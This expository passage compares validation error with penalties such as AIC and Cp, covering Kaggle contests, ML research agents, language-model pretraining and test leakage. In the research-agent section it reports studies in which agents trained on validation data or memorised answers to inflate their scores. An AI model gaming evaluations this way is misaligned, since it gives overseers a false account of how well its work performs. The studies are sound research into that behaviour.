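In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied test-set reuse without a shift in the data, using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the contest, and a private part that decides the final ranking. The split is usually random, so public scores that are systematically better than private ones suggest overfitting.

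In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within 2 points, and private accuracy was about as likely to be higher as public accuracy. The two agreed closely even in the contest with the most submissions, 35,247. In some contests, the top tenth of submissions had gaps of about one point. In statistical tests, there were also more gaps than chance should produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to affect the conclusions.

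Five contests had larger average gaps. In one, the split was not properly random, and the other four had very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples and one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

### AI agents that search for models

AI agents can now run the whole search: they write the training code, fit a model, read its score and revise the code, sometimes hundreds of times. MLE-bench, a standard test of these agents, consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its final submission would have ranked high enough among the human competitors. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the competitions with a 48-hour budget.

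In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. This gain looks partly like the result of overfitting to the validation set, but some of it must be luck. Test scores are noisy too, so picking the highest one would win more medals even if all the candidates were equally good.

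Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, investigated the rest of the gap. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a poor candidate could win through an easy split or a bug. One bug produced perfect validation scores on any split. *AIRA2* fixed the split once, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final model. A separate program computed the scores, and the agents never saw the labels in either 10% portion.

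The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that the agents outranked, on 30 of the competitions.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and report scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split, hidden labels | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed split, the agents kept improving. Choosing the final model by its search score, which they had been optimising for days, worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched 10%, so they had hardly overfitted the search data. Choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 percentile points, though some of that gain is again luck.

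The MLE-bench gap thus came mostly from noise and faulty measurement. The comparison changed the splits, the scoring and the access to labels at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting could appear as agents get more computing power.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using eight datasets that ranged from census records to image generation. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus saw only each model's validation score, for up to several hundred models per dataset. Performance on separate holdout data followed the validation scores closely throughout.

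They then tested how much the final strategy could depend on the validation set. They gave a second agent the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens, but no validation data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, its validation performance was within 5% of the first agent's or better. A description that short can carry very little information about individual validation examples.

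In another experiment, a one-bit version of the Ladder returned only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well as they did with full scores. With 50 models and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible feedback histories, which gives a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples. A tighter bound for accurate classifiers reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

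True overfitting appeared when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. A fresh agent working from a short description could not reproduce any of those 38 results. The coding agents in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which wrote software to analyse Quran recitations, also overfitted by memorising answers. They stopped doing this when their instructions included a paragraph saying there would be a held-out test.

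The cause is less clear in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026). One search improved the validation score by 0.041 but the test score by only 0.003, and another improved the validation score by 0.022 while the test score fell by 0.019. One pair of scores per search is not enough to tell whether the cause was lucky selection, adaptation to the validation labels, or a difference between the molecules in the two sets. Other discoveries did carry over to test data, including a gain of 0.17 on one drug property from better training data.

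*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adapts the Ladder's approach to agents that repeatedly modify themselves. The agent learns only whether each change passed a statistical test. The method divides a fixed error budget among all possible histories of passes and failures, so every test remains valid no matter how the agent chose the change.

A penalty like those in AIC and Cp would not have closed any of these gaps. The agents' candidates include ensembles and neural networks with no agreed parameter count. An agent told to minimise a formula based on training error could also lower the formula's value by memorising the training labels.

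### Language models trained in a single pass

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and many models see most of that text only once. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss at the current weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

If the model has not yet trained on the text in a batch, its current weights depend only on earlier batches. The loss before the update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current model's prediction error, like the loss on a validation set. Training already computes this loss, so the estimate needs no extra computation. It does require that the batches be in random order and contain no copies of earlier text. The last batches are enough to estimate the final model's error. An average over the whole run would be too high because it includes the losses of the early, barely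 trained weights.

The training loss then has almost no optimism to correct, and a penalty would make it less accurate. Chinchilla had 0.05 parameters per training token, so AIC would add 0.05 per token to a loss that is already right on average.

Computing power limits the size of the model instead. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens, so doubling the model halves the amount of text that the same budget can cover. Developers fit a formula to smaller runs, typically

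loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and choose the N and D with the lowest predicted loss for their budget. Here E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, point out that such formulas do not distinguish between fresh tokens and repeated ones.

### Repeated passes over limited text

From the second pass on, the model has already trained on every batch, so the loss before each update is a training error and is again optimistic. Developers may soon make repeated passes more often. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

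Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With the usual settings, held-out loss rose after too many passes over the data, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size, changing one setting at a time until no change reduced the held-out loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2 for 1.4 billion, compared with a standard value of 0.1. With the tuned settings, larger models always had lower held-out loss. On the fitted curve, the loss is about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest.

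AIC would have led to the opposite choice. At 200 million tokens, its penalty per token is 0.75 for the smallest model and 7 for the largest. The largest would rank below the smallest even if it predicted every training token perfectly, because the smallest model's training loss and penalty add up to less than 5.

The right amount of weight decay also depends on the number of passes over the training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that in a single pass, a weight decay of 1.0 gives a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. When the text repeats, a weight decay of 1.0 reduces the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70% and gives a lower loss at large budgets.

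Batch size also matters. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens and varied the number of text sequences per batch. For each batch size, she tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data on validation loss. The best validation loss was 2.977 with 64 sequences per batch and 3.124 with 512. In the later passes, batches of 16 gave a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher validation loss. Batch size does not affect the parameter count, so the batches of 16 would have had a lower AIC.

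Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens and added a second task, predicting the next token when some of the preceding ones were hidden. They chose the learning rate, weight decay and length of training by grid search. The extra task reduced the validation loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from 3.347 to 3.317, and that of the smallest by only about 0.006. Measuring differences this small requires a large validation set. Kim and colleagues used 4 million tokens for validation, Xu and colleagues used 10 million, and Min used 100 million.

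Validation text needs no human labelling, because the next token is the label. The only drawback of setting it aside is that the model cannot train on it. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with a supply of 200 to 400 million tokens, their extra task helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Their 10 million validation tokens are at most 5% of that supply, so replacing validation error with a penalty and training on those tokens would bring a much smaller gain.

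### Small labelled sets

Labels are often much scarcer than text, so validation sets can be small, and choosing settings on a small validation set can make the model worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of automated searches and found no such harm in about 60% of them. In the rest, the harm was usually mild, but some searches ended with a worse model than the default settings would have given.

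A penalised criterion can help here because it uses every label for fitting. It needs a reliable noise estimate and a formula for the effective degrees of freedom, such as those for ridge regression and the lasso. But Schneider and colleagues found that the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, was the least sensitive to overtuning of the methods they compared. So the formulas exist mainly for models that validation error already selects fairly safely. Cross-validation also uses every label for fitting, so the penalised criterion's remaining advantages are that it needs less computation and, if its assumptions hold, has less variance.

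### Dependent observations

A large dataset can contain little independent information. Suppose the 4,000 brain recordings were divided equally among the seven people, and the prediction errors for any two recordings from the same person had a correlation of 0.05. The average loss would be only as precise as one from about 136 independent recordings. To estimate the error on new people, the analyst must also keep all of a person's recordings together, in either the training set or the validation set.

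An ordinary penalty does not solve this problem, because it assumes independent noise. If the training data had the same structure, the correct Cp penalty for a predictor that is constant within each person, such as age, would be about 30 times the usual one. A penalty can work when the model describes the dependence, as an autoregression does for a time series. The analyst can then use AIC on the whole series, without leaving gaps around validation points.

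### Leaked test items

If test items appear in the training data, the score on them measures training error. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, but it has memorised 10% of the test items. Its measured accuracy is 64%, so it would rank above a model with a true accuracy of 62% and no leaked items.

Leaks are hard to rule out for agents based on language models, whose training data may include public datasets. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite the small gaps between validation and holdout results as partial reassurance, but both sets came from the same public sources, so memorisation could have raised both scores equally. They also recommend a better safeguard, which is to test on data collected after the model's training ended.

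A leaked test set cannot distort a criterion computed from the training data, but repeated training data can. If every observation appears twice, the log-likelihood doubles while the fitted parameters stay the same. On the log-likelihood scale, the correct penalty is then 2p, twice AIC's penalty of p. For a large pretrained model, the analyst often does not know what the training data contained and also has no valid penalty to apply.

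### Distribution shift

Models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images, even though Recht and colleagues had tried to copy the original data collection procedure. Validation error can differ greatly from the error on such shifted data and still lead to the right choice of model, because the shift may affect all the candidates in much the same way. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets.

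A penalised criterion has the same problem, since the training data contain no information about how future cases will differ. In the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, Takeuchi's penalty matched validation accuracy on corrupted images, but the validation images were clean. A small labelled sample from the new setting would address the shift directly, if the analyst can get one.

### A loss that differs from the task

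Lower validation loss often, but not always, goes with better performance on the task of interest. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, models with lower loss also did better on standard question-answering tests. The extra training task of Xu and colleagues lowered their largest model's loss and improved its results on six of eight such tests, including a gain of 10.2 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. It did not improve results on the other two.

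Kim and colleagues also found that choosing settings by the validation loss of a single model can give a worse ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained models. Using the best settings for a single model, they estimated that the ensemble's loss would approach 3.34 as they added more models. With more passes over the training data and less weight decay, each model overfitted more, but the estimate for the ensemble fell to 3.27.

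With held-out examples of the task, the analyst can directly measure how many questions a model answers correctly or how well it works in an ensemble. A penalty would not help here, because neither AIC nor Cp can measure these things.
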